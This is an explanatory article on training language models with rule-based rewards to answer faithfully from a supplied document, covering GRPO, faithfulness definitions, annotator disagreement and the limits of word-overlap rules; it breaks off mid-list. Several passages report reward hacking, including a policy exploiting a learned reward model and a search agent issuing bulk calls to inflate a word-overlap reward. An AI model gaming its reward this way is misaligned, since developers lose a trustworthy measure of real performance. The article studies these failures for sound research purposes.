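# Rule-based rewards for faithfulness in long-form answers: why checking free-form text against its context remains hard

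## Training a language model with rewards, and answers written from a document

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, and can then answer many questions using what it learned. But many users, such as law firms and help desks, give the model a document and want an answer based only on that document. Developers can train a model towards this with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training makes highly scored answers more likely. A few lines of code can score answers when the right answer is a single word, but nobody has yet written a program that reliably scores answers several sentences long.

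### Answering from a supplied text

The context is the text that the model receives along with the question, such as a contract that a user has questions about or an article to summarize. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step uses the question to find passages in a collection and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from those passages. RAG is popular with companies because they can update the collection without retraining the model, and because a reader can look up the passage behind an answer.

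Suppose the context is a museum notice that reads, "The museum opens at ten from Tuesday to Sunday. Children under twelve enter free." A visitor asks about bringing a family at the weekend, and the model writes, "The museum opens at ten on Saturday and Sunday. Children under twelve enter free, and adults pay eight euros." An answer is faithful when the context supports every statement in it. The notice gives no adult price, so this answer is unfaithful, even if adults do pay eight euros.

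Errors of this kind often come from the model's own memory. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that models may disregard the passage they are given and answer from what they learned before. A larger model has memorized more, so size alone may not help, and the paper's own measurements are mixed. On ConFiQA, a set of questions whose passages contradict common knowledge, the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) matched the passage's answer exactly 49.2% of the time, and the version with 70 billion did so 38.1% of the time. On a second set of the same kind, the larger model scored 54.2% and the smaller one 37.8%. Since a larger model does not reliably fix the problem, the remaining option is training.

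### Reinforcement learning on sampled answers

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a finished answer. Reinforcement learning can work without one, as long as there is a way to score whatever the model writes. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

Much current work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their aim was to save memory and computation. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect; an answer counts as good if it beats the prediction. GRPO does away with the second network and compares each answer with other answers to the same question:

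1. Sample a group of G answers to one question from the current policy.
2. Score each answer, which gives the rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide each difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the answer's advantage: A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
5. Apply that advantage to every token of the answer. A positive advantage makes those tokens more probable in future, a negative one less probable.

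Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from it are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Each difference squared is 0.25, so the average of the squares is also 0.25, and its square root, 0.5, is the standard deviation. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update pushes towards the first two answers as strongly as it pushes away from the other two. If only one of the four answers had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and that of each failure −0.58, so a success counts for more when it is rare.

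If all four answers get the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the question contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards, a model that succeeds with probability p gives G answers with the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question the model gets right one time in twenty, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, they estimate that it happens in 44% of groups of eight. Many developers screen their questions for this reason. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they often keep only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

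Rewards do not have to be 0 or 1, and when they are graded, the division in step 4 can magnify small differences. If a scoring model gives four answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A gap of 0.1 now reinforces the best answer more strongly than the gap between right and wrong did in the first example. This is useful if the 0.1 reflects a real difference in quality, but if it is noise in the scorer, the policy trains on that noise just as strongly. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so small gaps stay small, but Lambert notes that it also gives less weight to hard questions where only one or two attempts succeeded.

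Step 5 is also crude, because it applies a single number to the whole answer. If one sentence in a five-sentence answer is invented, training makes the four sound sentences more or less likely along with it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer version that scores each step of a piece of reasoning and gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onwards. That version needs a way to score individual steps.

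### The KL penalty

GRPO as first published also subtracts a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty from the training objective to limit how far the policy drifts from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this training. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the penalty for each token as q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, where p is the probability that the policy gives the token and q is the probability that the reference model gives it. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal, and 0.14 when training has raised a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Training multiplies the penalty by a coefficient, 0.04 in that paper, which sets how strongly it limits drift.

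The penalty is used because many rewards are accurate only on familiar text. A scoring model learns from answers that the starting policy wrote, so its scores may mean little once the policy writes very differently. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and add that the penalty slows training and limits what the policy can learn. Developers of several reasoning models have dropped it. Lambert connects this with longer training runs and with rewards that are harder to over-optimize, which are mostly rewards computed by rule.

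### Why developers came to like rule-based rewards

Before 2025, rewards usually came from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. A rule-based reward comes from a fixed program with no learned parts, such as one that compares the model's final answer with a known correct answer. A third option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the answer.

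DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, made rule-based rewards popular. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) first trained a version called R1-Zero with GRPO, sampling sixteen answers to each question and scoring them with two equally weighted rules. The accuracy rule gave a mathematics answer 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model had to put its result in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the program could find it. For programming problems, the rule ran the code against test cases. The format rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between the prescribed tags. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the average share of correct single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A peer-reviewed version of the paper later appeared in *Nature*, as Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model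 Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

Rule-based rewards are attractive partly for practical reasons. Comparing two strings takes almost no computation and no GPU memory, although running test cases can be slow. A rule gives the same answer the same score every time, so a developer who sees odd behaviour can work out what the rule rewarded. Nobody has to collect preference labels, which Si and colleagues give as a reason for using rules.

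The stronger argument against learned reward models is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without making the improvement the reward was meant to measure. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the main reason for keeping learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks, and it also documents a case. DeepSeek had no rule to apply to general requests, which included creative writing and factual questions, so it trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. When that model supplied the reward, the reward rose during training while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. In response, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

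A learned scorer can be accurate on a fixed test set and still fail as a training reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rules with learned models as checkers of mathematical answers. The learned models were clearly more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but during reinforcement learning the policy found patterns that they wrongly accepted as correct, and the rewards inflated. A fixed test set contains no answers from a policy trained against the scorer for thousands of steps, so accuracy on it is weak evidence of how reliable the scorer will be during training.

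Sources disagree about how far rules escape the problem. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls exact checks "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy". Verma (2026) is more cautious in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's record of failed and repaired training runs. Flattery cannot sway a rule, but the rule can still measure the wrong thing. Verma trained a model to answer questions by searching, and rewarded it by a rule that counted the words its answer shared with the correct one. The model began issuing search calls in bulk and training collapsed, because the rule neither penalized searching nor checked whether the answer rested on the passages found. Verma argues that a rule is hard to game only where passing the check is the same as doing the task, and this view fits the evidence better than *Soft-SVeRL*'s. The two are very nearly the same for a sum with one numerical answer.

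The phrase "rule-based rewards" also refers to written rules that a language model applies to an answer, as in the 2024 paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, which *QUBRIC* (2026) cites.

### Precision, recall and F1

The word-overlap score in Verma's search experiment is an example of F1, a measure used throughout this field, both as a reward and to test the scorers. F1 combines two simpler measures. In a hypothetical example, a checking program reviews 100 statements taken from answers, 20 of which have no support in the context. It flags 25 as unsupported, and 15 of those flags are right.

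Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 15 out of 25 or 0.60. Recall is the share of unsupported statements that the program flagged, 15 out of 20 or 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a program cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or only the one statement it rates most likely to be unsupported.

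F1 for the supported statements is calculated the same way. The program passed 75 statements, including 70 of the 80 that had support, so its F1 on that class is 0.90. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, which is 0.78 here. It helps because accuracy alone can make a poor program look good. A program that passed all 100 statements without reading them would be right 80% of the time, but its F1 on unsupported statements would be zero and its macro-F1 only 0.44.

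For short answers, F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "Japan" and the model writes "Kyoto, Japan", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. An exact-match rule would score this answer 0.

### Where the rules run out

All the successes of rule-based rewards described so far involve answers that a program can find and compare. *DeepSeek-R1* left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. The standards for a summary of a court judgment, or for a paragraph that answers a patient's question from a leaflet, are even less fixed than those for a proof. If a model is asked which country Super Mario comes from and replies "Japan", string matching can check the answer. But the model may instead write three sentences about the character's origin that contain the word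 "Japan" and two invented claims, which string matching would miss.

Si and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that checking the faithfulness of long, free-form answers directly with rules remains "a significant and unresolved challenge". Their rule-based method for training faithfulness, CANOE, instead scores a long answer through the short answer it leads to. Si and colleagues (2026) published the work in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026. In September 2026, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) still described extending reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks as a matter of having a language model judge the answers, an approach that depends strongly on how good the judge is.

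## What it means for an answer to be faithful to its context

One unsupported statement is enough to make an answer unfaithful, however many supported ones surround it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the rule as a formula. An answer a is unfaithful to a reference text R if

∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c

which means that the answer contains at least one claim c for which R does not provide sufficient evidence. R does not have to contradict the claim. If R has nothing on the subject, the claim fails as well.

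### Truth, relevance, completeness and citation

The formula has no term for truth, so a faithful answer can be false. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage containing the words "water has a smell". The faithful answer repeats that claim, even though it is untrue. A model that answers from this passage that water is odorless is correct about water but unfaithful to the passage. Rewarding the faithful answer makes sense when the user wants to know what a source says. A lawyer who asks what a contract provides, for example, needs to know its terms, including any mistakes, and must judge separately whether to trust it.

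Valjakka and colleagues instead define an answer as factually wrong if it contains a claim that R contradicts, or a specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is false. The two standards differ when an answer adds something true that R lacks. The researchers collected 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, labelled them by hand for truth, and had seven language models label them too, using short reference answers. On the 300 answers written by the model Mistral-7B, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 correct answers as hallucinated (the field's word for invented content) when its instructions described faithfulness, and it missed no incorrect ones. When the instructions described truth, it wrongly flagged 40 and missed 17. A developer who uses labels made for one standard to judge the other will therefore get errors mostly in one direction.

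Relevance and completeness depend on the question, which the formula also leaves out. The museum notice in the earlier example gave the opening hours and offered free entry to children under twelve. If a visitor asks whether a ten-year-old has to pay, a reply that gives only the opening hours is faithful but irrelevant. If the visitor asks about both hours and children's prices, the same reply is faithful but incomplete. An answer with no claims also satisfies the formula, since it contains nothing that could fail.

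In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) therefore use language models to judge separately whether an answer is grounded, their term for faithful, and whether it addresses the request. Their benchmark tests long answers written from documents. In one example, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded but gives no reason, so it counts as inaccurate.

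A citation points to a particular passage, so it can be wrong even when the context as a whole supports the statement. Suppose a model's context contains the museum notice, which says that children under twelve enter free, and the café menu. The model correctly reports the free entry but cites the menu. Its answer is faithful to the context, but a reader who follows the citation will find nothing about entry.

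### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned the idea of support into a test that people can apply. They call a statement s attributable to identified sources (AIS) if a generic hearer would, "with a chosen level of confidence", affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source material the system supplies with the statement. When a model answers from a single given document, P is that document, and the test measures faithfulness to it.

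The statement first has to make sense on its own. In Rashkin and colleagues' main example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that reply on its own, so the reader mentally rewrites it as a full statement about Harrison and the album *Wonderwall Music*. Rashkin and colleagues call the rewritten sentence an explicature and apply the test to it. The source passage gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, November 1968. It is reasonable to say that, according to this passage, Harrison was 25, although the passage doesn't state his age. The definition also fixes a time, because a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on when someone says it.

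In studies by Rashkin and colleagues, raters decided whether an output made sense before they saw the source. The researchers found this order crucial for keeping raters strict, because people readily fill in what a speaker leaves out, especially when they can see the source.

The definition relies on a generic hearer, which Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge is an idealization, and it leaves the level of confidence to whoever runs the test. Strict and lenient readers can therefore both apply the test correctly and reach different verdicts.

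### Contradicting a source and adding to it

An unfaithful statement can distort what the source says, which Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call an intrinsic hallucination in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, or add information from outside it, which they call an extrinsic hallucination. They studied five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by models and one by a journalist. Three annotators marked the words in each summary that the article didn't support.

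One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. A model's summary called Khan a former mayor. That claim is intrinsic because both Khan and the office come from the article. Another model dated the election to 2016, which is correct but extrinsic because the article gives no year. Later researchers, including Bao and colleagues, equate "intrinsic" with contradiction, but the original category is a little wider. It also covers a summary that called Goldsmith a former mayoral candidate, which the article neither confirms nor contradicts.

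Additions were much more common than distortions. Depending on the model, 63% to 72% of summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination, and 17% to 20% contained an intrinsic one. Journalists added material in 73% of their summaries, presumably from what they knew, but over 90% of the models' additions were wrong. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, so we can't infer current models' rates from these figures.

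Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on whether a summary may include true additions, but favoured allowing those that improve it. Bao and colleagues labelled such additions "benign", though they are still unfaithful under the strict formula. The choice of what to count as an error affects how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only clear, unwanted errors counted, and tied for seventh when benign and questionable content counted too.

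### Six hard cases

In formal logic, a text entails a statement if the statement is true in every possible world in which the text is true. Researchers who build language systems have mostly used a looser definition from 2006, which requires only that a typical reader with ordinary background knowledge would infer that the statement is most likely true. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) recounts the debate over this looser definition. One side wanted precise limits on how much world knowledge a reader may use, and the other wanted systems to model whatever inferences people naturally make. In the cases below, the strict reader stays close to the logical definition and the lenient reader follows the looser one.

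Readers may disagree about whether an answer is faithful even when it correctly adds up numbers from its context. Suppose the context is "*The Fellowship of the Ring* lasts 178 minutes and *The Two Towers* 179. *The Return of the King* lasts 201," and the answer is "The *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes." Rashkin and colleagues, who use these films as an example, allow arithmetic. A strict reader would still object that nothing in the context identifies the three films as the trilogy, while a lenient reader would accept the answer, knowing that they are. Both would accept "The three films last 558 minutes in total." Cheng and colleagues avoided the issue by telling their test-question writers to leave out anything that needed mathematics or expert knowledge.

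A single word can also add common knowledge that the context does not support. Suppose the context is, "Barack Obama flew to Berlin on Tuesday. The office of the President of the United States had announced the trip," and the answer begins, "President Obama flew to Berlin." A lenient reader will hardly notice the title. A strict reader will reject it because the context does not identify Obama as the president, and Maynez and colleagues also class a case of this kind as an intrinsic hallucination. Language models tend to accept such additions. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected true but unsupported details that models had failed to flag, and replaced them with false details of the same kind. The models then flagged 88.1% of the false details, which suggests that they had missed the originals because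 those matched the models' own knowledge.

Dropping a hedge can make an answer unfaithful while changing very little text. For example, the context might read, "Forty adults took the drug for a year. The researchers conclude that it may reduce the risk of stroke," and the answer, "The drug reduces the risk of stroke." This answer is better judged unfaithful, though a lenient reader might accept it as the gist, because the researchers did not commit themselves to the stronger claim and a patient might act on it. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) treats such changes as factual errors and gives the example of changing "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew".

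An answer can also join two supported statements with an unsupported link. Suppose the context reads, "The city closed Mill Bridge in March. Two shops beside the bridge went out of business in April." The answer is, "Two shops went out of business because the city closed Mill Bridge." A lenient reader may think the context implies this, since writers seldom put two facts side by side for no reason. A strict reader will count "because" as a third claim and find no evidence for it. Such links are easy to overlook. Bai and colleagues made test items by reversing the causal or temporal relation between two events without changing the events themselves. GPT-4o identified this type of error in 3% of cases when given no worked example, and no general-purpose model exceeded 27%, although two models that the researchers trained for the task reached 87% and 89%. These figures measure whether a model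 named the right type of error, so a model may sometimes have detected an error but labeled it as another type.

Omissions are harder to classify. Suppose the context reads, "The tablets relieved pain in eight of ten patients. Three of the ten developed liver damage." Asked how the trial went, the model answers, "The tablets relieved pain in eight of ten patients." Someone who checks each claim will find no error, however strict they are. Peisakhovsky and colleagues count it as a mistake when a model flags missing information as an inconsistency. In their study, models often made this mistake even when told to check only what the summary contained. Rashkin and colleagues told their raters the opposite, that an output which misrepresents its source by "missing important context" is not fully attributable. The first rule is easier to apply and keeps faithfulness separate from completeness,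 but under it this answer passes, as do answers that arrange several true claims so as to mislead.

The last case is a sentence that needs no support. The context is the museum notice again, and the answer is, "Thank you for asking! The museum opens at ten on Sunday." Taken literally, the thanks would fail the formula, because nothing in the notice supports it. Cheng and colleagues exempt claims that "do not require grounding", and even a strict reader has no reason to object, since the thanks conveys nothing about the museum. "Great question, this is a very popular museum" would need support, because the second half is a claim. Questions are less settled. The AIS definition does not cover a closing question such as whether the user has heard the album, and Rashkin and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

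### How far people agree

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Both are 1 when annotators always agree, and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

Rashkin and colleagues had five raters, from a trained team of nine, judge each output. Agreement among the raters (alpha) was 0.69 for news summaries, 0.74 for sentences describing tables, and 0.76 and 0.79 for two sets of conversational answers. Two of the researchers then rated 50 summaries and 50 answers and agreed on a joint verdict for each. The raters agreed with these verdicts less than with each other (0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for answers). The researchers were generally stricter, and they traced most of the differences to real ambiguity. In one case, the answer credited John Mayer with founding a charity, but the document's sentence about the charity gave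 only the surname.

Bao and colleagues chose harder material, 660 summaries of 66 passages. Automatic detectors had disagreed on most of the summaries. Two or three people from a group of 11, most of them specialists, annotated each summary. With two categories, clean and clearly unwanted error, agreement (alpha) was 0.75. It fell to 0.68 when summaries with benign additions were grouped with the clean ones, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third category. These figures are from after the annotators held discussions. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

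Peisakhovsky and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 on 150 summaries that they annotated twice. They also removed 181 examples from their benchmark because they could not tell whether a suspected error was real. Removing these examples makes the benchmark more reliable for ranking models, but its labels no longer show how often such unclear cases occur.

### Whether the disagreement is noise

Annotators may disagree because they overlook things or apply the rule loosely, in which case better procedures would fix this. Bao and colleagues' annotators agreed much more after talking to each other, although the instructions told them to keep their judgments if they were confident. In Rashkin and colleagues' project, a team leader checked samples of the summary ratings and judged 67% to be sound in the first batch and 100% from the fourth batch on, though the samples were small.

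Plain oversights are also common in published labels. Peisakhovsky and colleagues re-examined 500 summaries from an earlier dataset, all labeled as consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and people checked the suggestions and found at least one error in 128 of the summaries.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) offer an explanation in *Averaging Bias*. They suspected that people who give one label to a whole summary go by their general impression. If two of a summary's three sentences are faithful, the strict rule gives the summary 0, its lowest sentence score. The average is 0.67, however, and a busy annotator may call the summary faithful. To test this, they had five language models judge every sentence in four sets of summaries and compared the results with the existing human labels. On two sets, the human labels followed the average more closely than the minimum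 for all five models. On the other two sets, this held for three of the five models.

The comparison depends on the models judging individual sentences correctly, so the researchers also checked by hand some sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful. Of these 78 sentences, 61 were unfaithful. The check was small, but it suggests that a simple remedy would be to ask annotators about one sentence at a time.

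The other reading is that support comes in degrees, so some disagreement will remain however carefully people work. The best evidence comes from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who took 500 pairs of short sentences from five existing datasets. They asked 50 people per pair to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first, on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

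Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement was only noise around one correct value, in which case the ratings for each pair should form a single bell curve. They set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single curve and one that could use several. For most pairs, both models predicted those ten equally well. Where the predictions differed in accuracy, the model with several curves almost always did better, so the separate groups of opinion reappeared among raters whose ratings were not used to fit it. The disagreement also persisted when they varied how much surrounding text the raters saw.

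This shows that some disagreement is stable, but a rulebook might still remove it. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions light because they wanted to study the inferences people make naturally. A rule such as "a dropped hedge always fails" might lead many of the raters to agree. The evidence on faithfulness itself suggests that annotators miss many errors they would acknowledge if someone pointed them out, and that they still disagree about borderline cases after discussion.

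Stable disagreement among readers differs slightly from partial support. If all readers agree that a statement is doubtful, a reward of 0.5 describes their view well. But if half accept the statement and half reject it, as two separate peaks in their ratings would suggest, 0.5 matches nobody's judgment. The developer then has to decide which reader the model should learn to satisfy and, before scoring any answers, write down how that reader treats added facts, missing hedges and implied causes.

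## Why fixed rules can check a short answer but not a long one

A fixed rule can score an answer only if it has a reference answer to compare it with or a procedure that reaches a verdict in every case. A long answer has no single reference, because people can word the same fact in many ways. Whether the context supports the answer depends on meaning, which word overlap does not measure. A rule strict enough to reject bad answers therefore also rejects good ones, and loosening it lets bad ones through. This is the usual argument against rule-based rewards for long answers, and most of it is correct, although rules can do more than it suggests.

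### A target or a procedure

A fixed rule can check a short answer by comparing it with a list of acceptable answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such a rule in CRAFT, a training method they present in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* CRAFT trains a model on questions that require facts from several passages. Its answer rule puts the model's short answer in lower case, strips punctuation, articles and extra spaces, and gives 1 if the result equals an entry on the list and 0 if it doesn't. "The Beatles." and "beatles" both pass, while "the Fab Four" passes only if it is on the list. For names and dates, a few entries cover most of what a model will write.

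Other tasks have too many correct answers to list, but a rule can still check them if a program can test whether each answer works. For example, programmers can write a sorting function in many ways, and a rule can test each version by running it on unsorted lists.

Nobody has a fixed procedure that reliably checks faithfulness. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) write in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* that support between two natural-language texts "has no decision procedure", meaning a method that returns the right yes or no for every pair of texts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report the same gap for truth about the world, rather than support from a given text. They note that a program can check mathematics symbolically and run code, but no method checks long factual answers as consistently and precisely.

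The case against rules rests mainly on how the known ones fail. These papers report that a tool is missing but do not prove that it can't exist. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) comes closer to a proof. It shows that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which any faithful translation into a formal language requires, is harder than the halting problem. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, in every case. But the result covers mathematical prose in general, including the worst cases, so a program could still do well on leaflets and contracts.

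### One fact in many wordings

"The museum opens at ten" could also be written as "Doors open at 10 a.m." Suppose an answer makes five statements, each with only ten acceptable wordings, and they can appear in any order. There are then 10⁵ combinations of wordings and 120 possible orders, which gives 12 million good answers. The real number is larger because writers also merge and split sentences. A rule that requires an exact match with one reference answer will give 0 to almost all of them, and the policy will learn nothing.

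Formal mathematics has a milder version of the problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) calls a single official translation of an English theorem "too rigid", because competent mathematicians will write different but equivalent ones. But a checker can try to prove that two translations are equivalent, and treat them as the same if the proof succeeds. No such proof is possible for ordinary prose, so a rule can only measure how similar two texts look.

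### Shared words and shared meaning

The simplest measure of similarity is word overlap. Suppose a leaflet reads, "Patients should not take the tablets with alcohol." One answer paraphrases this warning, and another copies it but leaves out "not". The table gives each answer's word-overlap scores against the leaflet's eight words.

| Answer | Words | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
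| Don't drink alcohol when you take this medicine. | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Patients should take the tablets with alcohol. | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The dangerous, false answer scores almost four times as high as the faithful one. If a GRPO group contained only these two answers, the false one would get an advantage of +1 and the faithful one −1.

The obvious fixes don't help much. Comparing pairs of neighbouring words, so that word order counts, lowers the false answer's score to 0.77, but the paraphrase's score drops to 0 because it shares no pair with the leaflet. Requiring a "not" wherever the source has one catches this error, but it also rejects the correct answer "Avoid alcohol with the tablets" and accepts the false one "Patients should not worry about taking the tablets with alcohol", which has a word-overlap score of 0.78. A developer could add rules for "avoid", "worry"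 and so on, but each would need its own exceptions.

Setting a pass mark does not help either. Any mark low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the false answer, which scores higher, and a mark above 0.93 rejects both. The only nearly safe setting is to accept only sentences that appear word for word in the context, but this rewards copying. Si and colleagues saw their models start copying even when the exact-match reward applied only to short answers.

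These sentences are deliberately difficult for the rule, and overlap may well rise with faithfulness across a large sample of ordinary answers. But a training reward has to work on more than ordinary answers, because training also reinforces answers that score highly for reasons other than faithfulness.

### Length is not the obstacle

A computer can check texts far longer than any chatbot's answer. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Dozens of people compiled the code within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and several independent programs confirmed the proof. Two of those programs come with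 formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

Fixed rules can check even a very long Lean proof because Lean is a formal language. Each line has one meaning, and each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of inference rules. The checker applies the same rules at line 17 million as at line one. A five-sentence answer in English is far shorter, but its sentences can have several meanings, and no fixed set of rules covers the inferences a reader makes to get from the context to the answer.

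Even in Lean, someone has to judge whether the formal statement is the theorem people had in mind. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, shows how easily a formal statement can be wrong, using a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the two-line version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

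A valid proof can also accompany a paper whose main theorem it does not prove. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily assume so.

### Rules for parts of an answer

Developers can still use rules to check the parts of a long answer that have a target. A program can check that the answer has the required format, that every quotation is verbatim, that every cited passage exists, and that every name and number occurs in the context. But an answer can pass all these checks and still be false.

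Suppose the context has two passages. Passage 1 reads, "Residents claimed that the bridge was unsafe. The inspector, Ana Ruiz, examined it in 2019 and found no fault." Passage 2 reads, "The city repainted the bridge in 2021." The model answers, "In 2021, Ana Ruiz found that 'the bridge was unsafe' (passage 1)." The quotation and citation are correctly placed, the quoted words occur in passage 1, and the name and year both occur in the context. Yet the answer gives the wrong year and reverses the inspector's finding.

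A model can pass a format check without answering correctly, as CRAFT's training results show. The method requires the model to put its plan, chosen passages, reasoning and answer between separate tags. After 312 training steps, a model with half a billion parameters had largely learned the format but still rarely found the answer, with an average format reward of 0.97 and an average answer reward of 0.07.

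DeepMind's GopherCite, a question-answering model from 2022, supported its answers with quotations from web pages. Its decoding procedure guaranteed that the quoted text matched the source word for word, but people still had to rate whether a quotation supported the answer. A quotation check is more useful for finding false quotations, because quoted words that don't appear in the source are wrong whatever they mean.

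A failed number check proves less, because a faithful answer can include a number calculated from the context. The rule would reject "The city repainted the bridge two years after the inspection" because "two" doesn't appear in the context, even though the sentence is faithful. It would also reject the 558-minute total for the three films in the earlier example.

CRAFT's citation rule compares the passages the model says it will rely on with those the dataset marks as evidence. A perfect match earns 1, a partial overlap 0.5, and no overlap 0. If passages 2 and 5 out of ten hold the evidence, citing passage 2 alone earns 0.5, and so does citing all ten. Citing passages 2 and 5 earns the full reward even if the reasoning misreports both. To catch such errors, Liu and colleagues use a language model as a judge. It answers four yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether the cited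 passages support the claims in the reasoning.

Their results are still the best evidence here in favour of rules. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice, once with all the rewards and once without the judge's reward. For three sets of test questions, the table shows the share of outputs whose reasoning the judge found faithful overall.

| Test set | Before training | Rules only | Rules and judge |
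|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 58.5% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| HotpotQA | 83.3% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 76.9% | 94.7% | 96.8% |

About nine-tenths of the improvement came without the judge's reward, even though none of the remaining rules checked whether the reasoning was faithful. Perhaps a model that has to name the right passages and reach the right answer gains little by inventing the reasoning in between. The measurement looks fairly sound. On 500 outputs from MuSiQue, the judge agreed with human annotators 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the question.

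But these rules need a short correct answer to every question and a dataset that marks the evidence. A client who wants a contract summarized supplies neither. The experiment does support using proxy rewards, which reward something checkable that tends to accompany faithfulness.

### Translating the text into logic

A more ambitious proposal is to turn the prose into a formal language, where a program can check it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a system under the name Automated Reasoning checks. Its researchers, An, Bayless and colleagues, describe the system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. It works like this:

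1. A language model turns the source document into a list of variables and logical rules. If the document says that low-season admission costs 75% of the regular fee, one rule says that "isLowSeason" implies admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee.
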